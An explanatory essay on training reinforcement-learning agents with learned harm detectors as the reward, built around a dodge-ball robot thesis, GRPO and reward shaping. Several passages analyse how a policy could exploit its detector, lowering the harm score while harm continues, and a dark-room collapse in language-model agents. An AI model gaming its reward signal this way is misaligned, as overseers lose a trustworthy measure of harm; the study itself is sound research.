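# Learned Harm Predictors as the Reward in Policy-Gradient Training

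## Rewards, policy gradients and learned detectors

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and in most textbook problems a designer writes the formula for it, such as one point for every moment that a pole stays balanced on a cart. The number can also come from a second learned model, including one that recognizes harm. This model is a neural network that takes in what the program has just done and outputs a score for how likely it is that something bad happened, such as a collision, a lie or a cheated test. The training procedure then lowers the reward as the score rises. This is useful because people can often point to a harm much more easily than they can write a formula for it. But the score is only a proxy for the harm, and training the program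 to lower the score may not reduce the harm itself.

### The robot and its policy

Suppose a robot can slide left and right along a short track while a machine throws balls at it, much as in the dodge-ball benchmark that Richardson, Sur and Ben Amor proposed in *Should Robots Feel Pain?* The robot is the *agent*. The *state* is the information it has at a given moment, here its camera image and its own position. Its *actions* are sliding left, sliding right and staying put. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, say −1 if a ball hit it and 0 if none did.

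One run from the first throw to the last is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*, G. A robot that takes two hits has a return of −2. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

The policy also determines which situations the robot encounters. A robot that has learned to stay near the left end of the track meets different balls, from different angles, than one that wanders. A policy's state distribution is how often it visits each situation, and Bista (2026) stresses in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that every change to the policy changes this distribution.

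### The policy-gradient update

Training should raise the expected return, J. But J depends on how balls fly and bounce, and nobody has a differentiable formula for that. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, a family of methods that don't need one.

The argument is short. The probability of a whole episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the world's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum contain the policy's weights, so the terms for the starting state and for the physics have a derivative of zero and drop out. What remains is

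∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) · G ]

where

- ∇J is the direction in which to move the policy's weights to raise the expected return fastest;
- E is an average over episodes that the current policy produces (in practice, over a batch of them);
- Σ adds up the steps of an episode;
- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely;
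- G is the return, counted either over the whole episode or from that step on.

The training program estimates this average from a batch of episodes and changes the weights by the estimate times a small learning rate, α. An action followed by a high return becomes more probable. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a negative return reverses the direction of the update and makes the action less probable. Harm signals rely mostly on this second case.

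Williams worked out the smallest version, a unit with two possible outputs, and it fits the robot well. Let x = 1 mean that a ball is coming. The robot either steps aside (y = 1) or stays (y = 0), and a single weight w sets the probability of stepping aside, p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). For this policy ∇log π works out to (y − p)x, so with an immediate reward r the update is

Δw = α · r · (y − p) · x

In this example, w starts at 0, so p = 0.5, and α = 0.5. The robot stays, the ball hits it, and r = −1. Then Δw = 0.5 × (−1) × (0 − 0.5) × 1 = +0.25, and the probability of stepping aside next time rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. The robot was never told that stepping aside was correct, but there are only two actions, so making staying less probable made stepping aside more probable.

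If the robot had stepped aside and received 0, the update would have been zero, so in this setup it learns only from being hit. Subtracting a reference level b, called a baseline, from the reward lets it learn from both outcomes. The difference, r − b, is the *advantage*. Suppose staying always leads to a hit and stepping aside never does. The average reward at p = 0.5 is then −0.5. With b = −0.5, a hit after staying and an escape after stepping aside each move w by +0.125. Without the baseline, the updates are +0.25 and 0, which also average 0.125. The baseline therefore removes the noise in this example without changing the average update. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Real training runs are noisy enough that nearly all of them use one.

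This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the −1 came from, because the update needs the derivative of the policy's log-probabilities but only the value of the reward. Bista concludes that the same estimator works when the reward comes from a simulator, a physical robot, a model of human preferences or a rule with no derivative. A collision network can therefore replace the formula. If it scores the hit at 0.9, the reward is −0.9 and w moves by +0.225. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

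The network's mistakes affect the policy through the same update. If the robot steps aside and the ball misses, but the network still gives a score of 0.9, w changes by −0.225 and the robot becomes less likely to dodge. The policy can also exploit the network without access to its internals, because trial and error can find behavior that lowers the score while the harm continues.

### From a torque threshold to a learned model

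The obvious alternative to learning a harm predictor is to write a rule for harm by hand. Richardson and colleagues give a one-line example of what they want robotics to move away from, a rule that sets pain to 1 if the torque on the arm exceeds a threshold. They object that reinforcement learning already uses "pain" in the form of negative reward, but a human expert has to specify how to compute it, and the result fits little beyond one task. They also argue that no one can program every damaging state in advance. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it gives a motive for learned signals but no evidence that they work better. The example is still fair, because a torque threshold would trigger when the robot lifts a heavy box but not when a ball cracks its camera. But anyone can see both problems by reading the rule, which is not true of a neural network.

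A *harm detector* estimates whether harm is happening or has already happened, while a *harm predictor* estimates the probability of harm within the next k steps. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) use h(s) for the quantity a detector would have to estimate, which is 1 if the current state is undesirable and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, the simulator supplies h(s). Among the earlier work they describe, Lipton and colleagues (2016) trained a module to predict the probability of a catastrophe and built that prediction into the learning objective. Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) used a similar prediction to block actions without changing the reward, setting an action's probability to zero when the predicted risk passed a threshold.

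When a detector is used in the reward, the penalty comes at the moment of impact, and the return has to pass it back to the earlier step where the robot drifted into the ball's path. A predictor puts the penalty close to that step. But the return already adds up future rewards, so a perfect predictor can penalize the robot up to k times for a single hit instead of once. A predictor's correct output also depends on the policy, since a ball flying at a robot that dodges well is not much of a danger. Lambert similarly notes that the training targets of value functions, which estimate the return still to come, shift whenever the policy does. An impact detector has less of this problem because the correct label for a hit doesn't depend on which policy led to it, though a new policy can still produce camera images unlike any in the detector's training data.

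Either model needs labels, which can come from several sources. The robot's own sensors can provide them. For example, an accelerometer spike can mark the camera frames just before it as dangerous, and the training is then self-supervised because no human is involved. Episodes that end in failure can also provide labels. In CartPole, the standard pole-balancing exercise, an episode stops when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off its track. A program can label the last state as a failure and the k states before it as "failure within k steps", provided it leaves out episodes that merely ran out of time. People can label recordings by hand, or another model can do the labeling. A *judge* is a language model that is prompted to score a second model's output. Judges are cheap, although Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than purpose-trained reward models on benchmarks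 for that task. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. It must first be trained on labels from one of the other sources.

A detector flags a case when its score for that case is above a chosen threshold. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. How common the harm is matters as much as either rate. If 20 of 1,000 episodes are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 18 of the harmful episodes and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so nearly three in four of the penalties fall on harmless behavior.

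### When the agent is a language model

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The state is the prompt plus the text so far. In the usual setup, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response, a learned model scores the whole response, and there is no discounting. The scoring model is typically a model of human preferences, but "any other classification model" can take its place, such as a deception detector. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the same whole-response scoring, in which typically only the last token gets a reward.

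In papers on robots the reward is given per step, but in papers on language models it is often given per response. Some reward models, such as process reward models, do score each step of a chain of reasoning. When the whole response gets a single score, one deceptive sentence in a page of honest text lowers the probability of every token on the page. Training singles out the deceptive sentence only by averaging over many responses.

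A common algorithm for this setting is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them. The advantage of each response is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response shares that advantage. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a separate value model. GRPO also clips its updates to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

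Suppose the model writes four responses to a prompt and the harm detector flags one, for rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is −0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the flagged response gets an advantage of −1.5 and the others get +0.5 each. If the detector flags all four or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In a group of 16 with one flag, the flagged response gets −3.75, so a flagged response is penalized more when flags are rarer in its group. A lone false alarm is penalized as much as a correct flag. Lambert discusses a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation because dividing gives more weight to prompts whose scores hardly vary. The drawback, which Lambert also discusses, is that a rare outlier may be the most informative response in the group.

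Many runs add a *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty also helps when the reward comes from a learned detector, because responses close to the reference model's are more likely to resemble the ones the detector learned from. But according to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

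### Harm scores and preference scores

A learned harm signal enters the policy-gradient update in the same way as the better-known reward models trained on general human preferences. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the general approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The user's feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model trains the agent. The hope is that the reward model comes to capture the user's intentions in full, including everything the user would not want. The paper lists as an advantage that people can check whether a failure lies in the reward or in the policy, because the reward is a separate model. This advantage also applies to harm detectors.

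The standard preference model learns from pairs of responses, and the probability that people prefer response i to response j depends only on the difference between their scores, rᵢ − rⱼ. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. A harm detector learns from cases individually labeled harmful or harmless, and it outputs an estimated probability of harm, where zero means "no harm". This difference matters little for the policy update, because a baseline cancels any constant added to the reward, but it matters much more for setting a threshold or counting the detector's errors.

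A harm score is also much narrower than a preference score, which has to combine usefulness, accuracy, tone and safety. A robot that parks in a corner no ball can reach gets the lowest possible harm score, and so does a language model that refuses every request. Designers therefore usually add a task reward and train on r = r_task − λ·d, where d is the detector's score and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much task reward one unit of detected harm cancels.

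## A robot rewarded by its own collision detector

For *Pain-Inspired Intrinsic Reward For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Richardson (2018) built the dodge-ball robot in a simulator and trained it with a policy gradient, using a penalty from a learned collision detector. Dodging is the robot's only task, so there is no other reward to weigh against the penalty, and nearly everything the robot learns depends on the detector. The thesis covers each step from sensor readings to reward. It also reports a failure with eight balls in the air, where the trained robot dodged about as well as the best of six simple policies that ignored the camera.

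Most of the detector came from earlier work at Arizona State University, where Heni Ben Amor supervised both projects. *Robots that anticipate pain* (Sur and Ben Amor, 2017) showed that a robot could learn to predict physical contact by a person without anyone labeling its training data. Sur's master's thesis on the same system, *Robots that Anticipate Pain* (2017), gives the formulas that Richardson reused. Sur left reinforcement learning to future work, and Richardson took it up a year later.

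### A score for unexpected motion

The detector compares how the robot moved with how a model predicted it would move, without using a touch or force sensor. A large difference suggests that something pushed the robot. Sur took the idea from animal motor control, in which the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict the resulting sensations. Because the robot's action is one of the model's inputs, the detector can discount jolts that the robot causes itself, such as those from a fast arm movement, which a simple torque threshold can't do.

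Both theses call the model of the robot's motion the deep dynamics model. It is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state (position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity) and one of five actions (full or half speed to either side, or no movement). Richardson collected 200,000 state-action pairs by having the robot take random actions in a safe environment, then used 80% for training and split the rest between validation and testing. Nobody had to label the data, because the correct output for each pair is the state the robot recorded next.

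A single prediction gives no indication of how far to trust it. Richardson therefore ran the network 64 times on the same input with dropout switched on. Dropout turns off a random share of the network's units on each pass, so the 64 predictions differ, and the spread between them serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Their mean is E[ŝ] and their variance is Var[ŝ]. With s as the state that the robot actually reached, the collision score Δ takes three steps to compute:

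δ = E[ŝ] − s

τᵢ = exp(δᵢ − 2·Var[ŝ]ᵢ)

Δ = ‖τ‖

The first line gives the prediction error. The second takes each component i of the state, such as the sideways velocity, subtracts twice the variance from its error, and takes the exponential. The third combines the results into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Richardson calls Δ an exponentially smoothed norm, but the formula doesn't average over time. The exponential amplifies large errors. According to Sur, this makes contact easier to tell from normal movement and reduces false positives.

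A time step counts as harmful when Δ is above 250. For a state with twelve components, a perfect prediction with no variance makes every τᵢ equal to 1, so Δ is √12, or about 3.5. For one component to push Δ past 250 by itself, its error minus twice its variance has to exceed about 5.5, in whatever units the state uses. Δ climbs steeply above that level. With no variance, an error of 6 gives about 400 and an error of 9 gives about 8,100.

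### How the detector performed

Richardson trained 18 versions of the dynamics model, with different layer sizes, activation functions and dropout rates. Richardson set each version's threshold above its highest score in any evaluation simulation without a hit, then chose the version that missed the fewest hits. Over 150 simulations, that version had 0 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its scores for hits were usually orders of magnitude larger than its scores for simulations without a hit.

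Richardson chose the threshold to produce zero false alarms on these same simulations, so a fresh set could easily contain a harmless slip that scores above 250. The ten missed hits are hard to interpret because Richardson does not state how many of the 150 simulations contained a hit. The detector's recall would be 90% if 100 of them did and 80% if 50 did. Richardson acknowledges that a missed collision may have been too gentle to do harm, but thinks it more likely that the detector was wrong.

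These counts are also per simulation, while the reward depends on individual time steps. A simulation with a hit counts as correctly classified even if the score crosses the threshold at the wrong moment. With several balls in the air, detecting one hit would be enough to classify the simulation correctly, even if the detector missed the others. So a low error rate per simulation doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the reward.

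### The network that anticipates collisions

The detector reacts only after a ball has struck, which is too late for the robot to dodge. Both theses therefore include a second network, a harm predictor that learns from camera images labeled using the detector. When the detector registers a collision, the images leading up to it serve as examples of what precedes one.

Sur's predictor estimated the chance of contact at each of ten time steps over the next two seconds. For the main experiment, ten people each spent about ten minutes approaching a Baxter robot. They turned back without touching its moving arm in 40–50% of the approaches and touched it in the rest. Sur trained the predictor on data from nine of them, used the tenth person's data for validation, and tested on three new people. With depth images as input, all ten outputs fired before contact about 90% of the time for two of the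 new people and about 75% of the time for the third.

The predictor did much worse in a simulated test. Sur trained it on a robot arm near a bar that rotated clockwise, then tested it with the bar rotating the other way. With depth images, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.56 to 0.05. Precision (the share of alarms that were correct) fell from 46% to 7%. Recall (the share of collisions caught) rose from 76% to 86%, but only because the predictor raised so many alarms, so looking only at recall would have been misleading. If the predictor had supplied the reward at that point, more than nine in ten of its penalties would have been wrong.

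Richardson needed a faster predictor, because a ball took less than two seconds on average to reach the robot. The new one made 65 predictions per second. It took in one image at a time and kept a memory of the earlier ones, instead of reprocessing the last five images each time. Richardson trained, validated and tested it on 2,800 videos, and it classified 91.2% of test frames correctly. The labels came from the detector, so this figure measures how often the predictor agreed with it, including on any frames the detector mislabeled.

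For the one-ball task, Richardson wrote a simple rule that checked the predictor at every step after the tenth. If a collision looked likely, the robot moved left or right at random. Otherwise it stayed put. Richardson reports that this solved the task but doesn't give hit counts. The earlier predictor, which made five predictions per second, had failed.

Only the predictor was learned in this success. The rule is fixed, so there was no reinforcement learning. The predictor's correct output also doesn't change with the policy, because Richardson trained it on a stationary robot. It therefore estimates the chance of a hit if the robot stays where it is, which is what the rule needs. Richardson was surprised that the predictions stayed accurate while the robot was dodging.

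### Training on the detector's score

For the eight-ball task, Richardson replaced the fixed rule with a policy network and trained it by policy gradient. Richardson describes the method as combining the detector, the predictor and policy gradients. One of the policy networks used the same type of layer as the predictor, but the reward came from the detector alone. The predictor's 91.2% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the reward's quality, and a policy trained on the predictor's output remains untested.

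The reward at each time step followed three rules:

- If Δ was above the threshold, the reward was −c·Δ, where c is a scaling constant.
- If Δ was below the threshold, the reward was 0.
- If Δ stayed below the threshold for the whole episode, every step in that episode earned +1 instead of 0.

Richardson trained the policy with REINFORCE, using discounted returns. The update as printed has no baseline. Richardson tried four policy networks, which all received camera images and the robot's state and action, and differed mainly in how they handled images and memory. The best was a convolutional network with a simple recurrent layer, a design Richardson chose after comparing recurrent networks on standard memory tests.

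Richardson compared the trained policies with six baselines. Five repeated a single action throughout, and the sixth picked actions at random. Richardson ran every policy, trained or baseline, through ten sets of 50 simulations and counted the collisions. The best trained policies beat five of the six baselines and roughly matched the other, but Richardson states that they did not solve the task.

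Richardson is somewhat encouraged that training converged on consistent behavior. But none of the six baselines reacts to the balls. If one of them does as well as the trained policy, the hit counts are no evidence that the trained policy was reacting to the balls. It could have learned to drive to the same good spot every time.

The thesis offers two explanations for the failure. First, nobody else had attempted the eight-ball task, so it might not be reasonably solvable in that form. Second, the simulator, V-REP, was slow. It checked for collisions every 50 milliseconds while its physics ran in 5-millisecond steps, so Richardson had to make it update ten times as often to record true hits. It also couldn't run many simulations in parallel on one computer, which limited the search for good training settings.

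A third possibility is that the reward was bad. To distinguish this from the other two, Richardson would have needed to train a second policy the same way but with a hand-engineered reward, such as −1 for every true contact. Richardson mentions "varying reward signals", but the results chapter reports no such comparison. The comparison would have been easy to set up, since the simulator was already recording true contacts, which slowed it considerably. If the second policy had also failed, the problem would probably be the task or the training method, but if it had learned to dodge, we would have reason to suspect the detector. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether a learned collision signal is better or worse than the formula it replaced, or even whether it was good enough to learn from.

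It is also unclear whether the policy learned to evade the detector. Richardson reports the rewards during training and the collisions of the finished policies, but does not compare the detector's output with the true contacts as the policy changed. If the policy was learning to be hit in ways that score below 250, that comparison would have shown the detector's recall falling.

### What people still chose

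Richardson writes that the value the policy gradient uses is "no longer hand-engineered" for this task. That is true of the dynamics model, which learned what normal motion looks like from the robot's own data. But people still made several decisions between that model and the reward:

- The threshold. Richardson used true collision data from the simulator to set it, and names this as a drawback. The choice among the 18 models depended on the same data. The dynamics model is self-supervised, but the complete detector isn't quite.
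- The scale. The thesis doesn't give a value for c, and a lot depends on it. Take an episode of 100 steps and ignore discounting. If c were 1/250, a hit that barely crossed the threshold would cost about 1 point directly, while the loss of the clean-episode bonus would cost 100. If c were 1, the same hit would cost about 250 directly.
- The bonus of +1 per step. This is an ordinary hand-written rule, and it makes the detector's false negatives much more expensive. If a ball hits the robot and the detector misses it, the episode doesn't merely escape a penalty. It earns the highest reward available, and every action in it becomes more likely, including the ones that led to the hit.
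- The training environment. By deciding where the robot took its random actions, Richardson decided what the detector would treat as normal.

There were smaller choices too, such as which quantities to include in the state and how heavily to subtract the variance. The finished reward still has a threshold set by a person, like the torque rule that Richardson and colleagues rejected, but the threshold now applies to the error of a learned model. This makes the method more general, because it would also work on a robot with no torque sensor. However, the threshold is harder to interpret, because an engineer can look up how much torque an arm can bear but has no similar reference for Δ.

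The exponential also makes an error of 9 score about twenty times as much as an error of 6, so the policy gains more from avoiding one hard hit than from avoiding ten light ones. That may be sensible if hard hits do more damage. But Richardson evaluated the policies by counting hits, so a policy could have improved its reward while hitting things more often.

### Surprise as a proxy for harm

The detector measures how unexpected the robot's own motion is, which is only a proxy for damage. The resulting weaknesses are inferences from the formulas and the training setup, and neither thesis tests them.

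The detector can miss damage that is predictable. Suppose a robot's wheel grinds against its casing whenever it drives at full speed, including while the 200,000 training pairs were being collected. The dynamics model would learn the resulting motion as normal, and Δ would stay low while the wheel wore away. The detector would also miss damage that doesn't change the robot's motion, such as an overheating battery or a scratched lens. Richardson suggests adding sensors for heat, chemicals and electrical signals in future work, which would help detect some of this damage.

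The opposite error is to penalize the robot for something surprising but harmless. Richardson notes that the simulated robot often slipped and fell out of line on its own. The high threshold keeps these slips from counting as collisions, at least in the evaluation simulations, but it also misses weaker hits. No threshold can fully separate slips from hits if a bad slip disturbs the robot's motion more than a light ball does.

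Some evidence suggests that surprise can work as a safety signal. *SMiRL* (2019) describes agents trained to minimize surprise, and reports that adding this goal to a task reward can improve learning where catastrophes are also surprising. Dodge-ball fits that condition fairly well, since a robot on a flat floor has few other reasons to lurch sideways. Object handling fits it badly because it requires new contacts, which are also surprising. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead rewards surprise to encourage exploration, because a penalty for painful impacts alone taught the robot to avoid all contact.

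An agent that only avoids surprise can also easily succeed by going somewhere nothing unexpected happens and staying there. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark room problem. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, produced it in language-model agents. The agents worked on multi-step tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, and earned a small extra reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. Under standard GRPO, every ALFWorld run that kept this reward ended with near-perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks.

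Wang attributes this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the small prediction reward can account for most of the difference between them, and the division scales that difference up to the usual size. Changing the reward's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had no clear effect, because the division cancels the coefficient. Removing the division brought performance back to the level of agents without the extra reward. Richardson's printed update has no such division, so Wang's result doesn't explain the eight-ball failure, but it does show that a small weight on a surprise signal may offer no protection in a modern training setup.

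The formula for Δ creates two further problems. The first comes from the variance term, which keeps the detector from flagging a collision when the model is merely uncertain, but also gives the same jolt a lower score where the model is less certain. If one component has an error of 8 and a variance of 0.5, its score is e⁷, or about 1,100, and the detector flags it. If the variance is 1.5, the score is e⁵, or about 150, and the robot isn't penalized. Sur describes the term as a confidence bound, but such a bound normally subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Subtracting the variance itself makes the reduction grow much faster once the model is very uncertain.

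Policy-gradient training could push the policy toward states where the 64 predictions disagree, because the same hits receive smaller penalties there. Such states are probably not hard to find. Sur noticed that simple random actions kept a robot arm near the center of its range, and designed a sampling method with momentum to cover more of it. Richardson's description mentions only random actions. A policy that keeps driving at full speed in one direction would soon reach positions that are rare in data collected with random actions.

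The second problem is that Δ uses the signed error δᵢ instead of its absolute value, and Sur's thesis prints the same formula. If the robot's velocity is 8 units lower than the model predicted, δᵢ is +8 and the component scores about 3,000, but if it is 8 units higher, δᵢ is −8 and the component scores 0.0003, less than the 1 it would get for a perfect prediction. As printed, the formula gives very different scores for that component to a ball that knocks the robot left and an equally hard one that knocks it right. A real collision disturbs many components at once, and some of the errors will usually be positive, which may be why the detector worked as well as it did. The code may also have taken an absolute value that both theses left out of the formula.

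Richardson warns in the thesis that a detector whose dynamics model learned on flat ground could produce many false negatives if the robot moved onto very different terrain, such as sand. False positives seem the more obvious danger, since on sand the robot would keep moving less than the model predicts, even with nothing hitting it. The printed formula allows both. Suppose that velocities to the right are positive and that the sand halves the robot's speed. When the robot drives right, its velocity is lower than predicted, so the error is positive and Δ rises. When it drives left, a predicted velocity of −10 becomes −5, so the error is negative and that component of Δ falls almost to zero. If the errors were large enough to cross the threshold, training would penalize the robot for driving right but not for driving left, whether or not anyone was throwing balls at it.

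## How a learned harm signal changes the objective

Richardson's robot had nothing to do except dodge. Most robots also have a job, and a designer who adds a harm penalty wants a certain balance between the job and the harm. Suppose the robot now carries parts along its track while the balls fly. Let h be 1 at any step where a ball hits it and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the designer wants the policy that maximizes

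J_intended = E[ Σ (r_task − λ·h) ]

Outside a simulator, the training program usually has no access to h, so it maximizes

J_trained = E[ Σ (r_task − λ·d) ]

Here r_task is the reward for carrying parts, while d and λ are again the detector's score and the penalty weight. The two objectives differ by

J_trained − J_intended = λ · E[ Σ (h − d) ]

With λ = 10, each hit the detector misses makes the policy's score 10 points too high, and each false alarm makes it 10 points too low. These errors do damage only if they differ between policies, since an equal error for every policy wouldn't change which one scores best. The differences depend on where each policy takes the robot.

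### From a formula to a data set

A hand-engineered reward puts the whole specification in one place. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars, using a penalty that starts 8 cm from a pillar's surface and grows with the square of how far the arm intrudes. Anyone can work out from the formula that hovering 4 cm from one pillar incurs a quarter of the maximum penalty for that pillar.

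When the harm signal is learned, people still shape the penalty through several choices. The training data determine which harms the model has seen. The labels determine what counts as harm, so a hit that the labelers overlook becomes an example of safe behavior. The threshold, if there is one, sets how readily a penalty is applied, the prediction horizon k sets how early it comes, and λ sets its size.

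These choices interact. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a catastrophe predictor on batches that were half dangerous states and half safe ones. This is a sensible way to learn about rare events, but it inflates the scores. If only 1% of all states are dangerous, a network that fits such batches perfectly gives a score of 0.5 to a state whose real risk is 1%. With λ = 1, the agent's penalty for that state is then half the penalty for a certain catastrophe, although nobody chose to make it that large.

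| | Hand-engineered reward | Learned harm signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The designer who writes the formula | The people who collect data, label it and choose the threshold, horizon and λ |
| What people can inspect | The formula | The data, the labels and the model's scores on test cases |
| Unforeseen cases | The formula applies as written, even where it makes no sense | The model may recognize a new harm or give it an arbitrary score |
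| Change over time | None until someone edits the formula | Possible at every retraining, even if nobody means to change the goal |

Labelers may not know that their labels help determine the reward. Someone who marks a gentle bump as "no collision" to keep a data set tidy is also allowing the robot to bump things gently. The designer still makes some decisions, such as Richardson's threshold and bonus.

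The main argument for the learned signal is still that it covers cases nobody foresaw. A formula can use only measured quantities. Hao's formula needs the position and radius of each pillar, which the simulator supplies during training. A model that takes in camera images could penalize closeness to an unmeasured pillar or to a person, but only testing can show whether it would do so correctly.

A less familiar problem is that retraining the detector changes the objective. Suppose that λ is 10 and that a fast policy earns 10 points of task reward with a total harm score of 0.10 per episode, while a careful policy earns 9 points with a harm score of 0.02. The fast policy scores higher overall, 9.0 to 8.8. Retraining the detector on more data then raises the fast policy's harm score to 0.15 and leaves the careful policy's unchanged. Now the careful policy scores higher, 8.8 to 8.5, although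 neither policy behaves any differently. The new detector may well be better, but results from before and after the update are no longer comparable.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add a changing signal to a task reward from methods that replace the task reward with such a signal. A harm penalty added to a task reward belongs to the first group, and task performance can still be measured on a fixed scale. Richardson's eight-ball reward came entirely from the detector and a rule based on it. If Richardson had retrained the detector during that run, only the count of true collisions would have been comparable before and after the change.

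### Counting one crash several times

A harm predictor can penalize the same crash at several steps. Suppose λ = 1, there is no discounting, and the predictor looks five steps ahead. If a robot is heading for a wall and the predictor gives a score of 1 at each of the five steps before the crash, the total penalty is 5. A second robot that drives beside the wall for fifty steps at a score of 0.1, without incident, also gets a total penalty of 5. Under the intended objective, the penalty would be 1 for the first episode and 0 for the second.

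The predictor may be accurate here. A 10% chance of a crash within five steps is about 2.1% per step, and a robot facing that risk gets through fifty steps unharmed about 35% of the time, so the second robot was lucky. Over many episodes, an accurate predictor's scores add up to about five times the number of crashes, because nearly every crash falls within the horizon of five earlier steps. This double counting has much the same effect as setting λ five times too large, and dividing λ by k roughly corrects it.

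That fix stops working when the policy changes and the predictor doesn't. Once the robot has learned to steer well, driving beside the wall may be almost free of risk, but an old predictor still gives a penalty of 0.1 per step. If the wall is sixty steps long, the total penalty is 6 for driving past it and 5 for crashing into it, so the robot is penalized less for crashing. An old predictor can also reduce the penalty for sudden crashes. If the robot swerves into the wall from a spot that used to be safe, it gets a high harm score for one step instead of five, and the total penalty is only 1.

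Designers sometimes want to penalize closeness even when it is harmless. Hao's arm could not observe the pillars' size or exact positions. A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so adding a penalty for each step favors shorter paths that pass close to it. Arms trained without the proximity term passed within 9.6 mm of a pillar, while arms trained with it kept 47.9 mm away and took paths about 19% longer. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 3 cm to 5.5 cm without retraining, arms trained without the term reached the goal safely less than 10% of the time, against more than 88% for arms trained with it. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

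The penalty on near misses thus had an effect that a heavier penalty on hits mostly did not. A learned predictor can have the same effect because its score rises before contact. But Hao chose the 8 cm margin deliberately, whereas the margin a predictor creates depends on the predictor's horizon, its training data and how well the policy that produced those data could steer.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

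One way to avoid double counting is to penalize changes in the predicted risk instead of its level. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds an extra reward to guide training. Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress toward a goal, and learned to ride in circles to collect it.

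Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that rules this out. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this reward to each step from a state s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what it does to the return, write out the discounted sum for the first three steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, this telescoping sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), however the agent got from start to finish. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, or if the episode never ends and discounting shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

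For a harm predictor with score p, the natural potential is Φ = −λp. With λ = 1 and γ = 1 again, the robot heading for the wall receives a shaping reward of −1 when it becomes certain to crash, because its score jumps from 0 to 1. The shaping reward is zero for the next four steps because the score doesn't change. At the crash the episode ends and the potential returns to zero, which gives the robot +1. The robot beside the wall receives −0.1 when it arrives and +0.1 when it leaves, so the shaping rewards sum to zero for both robots.

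Shaping removes the double counting, but it also removes the penalty. If the task reward doesn't already penalize crashes, the best policy will still crash whenever doing so increases the total task reward. If the task reward subtracts 1 per crash, shaping moves that penalty forward to the moment when the crash becomes certain, which is when the robot made its mistake. This can speed up learning about a harm that the reward already penalizes, but it can't add a new prohibition.

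A designer could try to keep the penalty by leaving out the reward that cancels it at the end of the episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change the best policy, which is usually a bug but would be the aim here. A crash would then receive a total penalty of exactly 1, however early the predictor's score rose, and driving past the wall would receive none, as the designer wanted. But the total would be a penalty on the final state's score, so the method only works for harms that end the episode or that the predictor can still detect when it ends. If a robot hits a person and drives on, the later fall in the score cancels the penalty.

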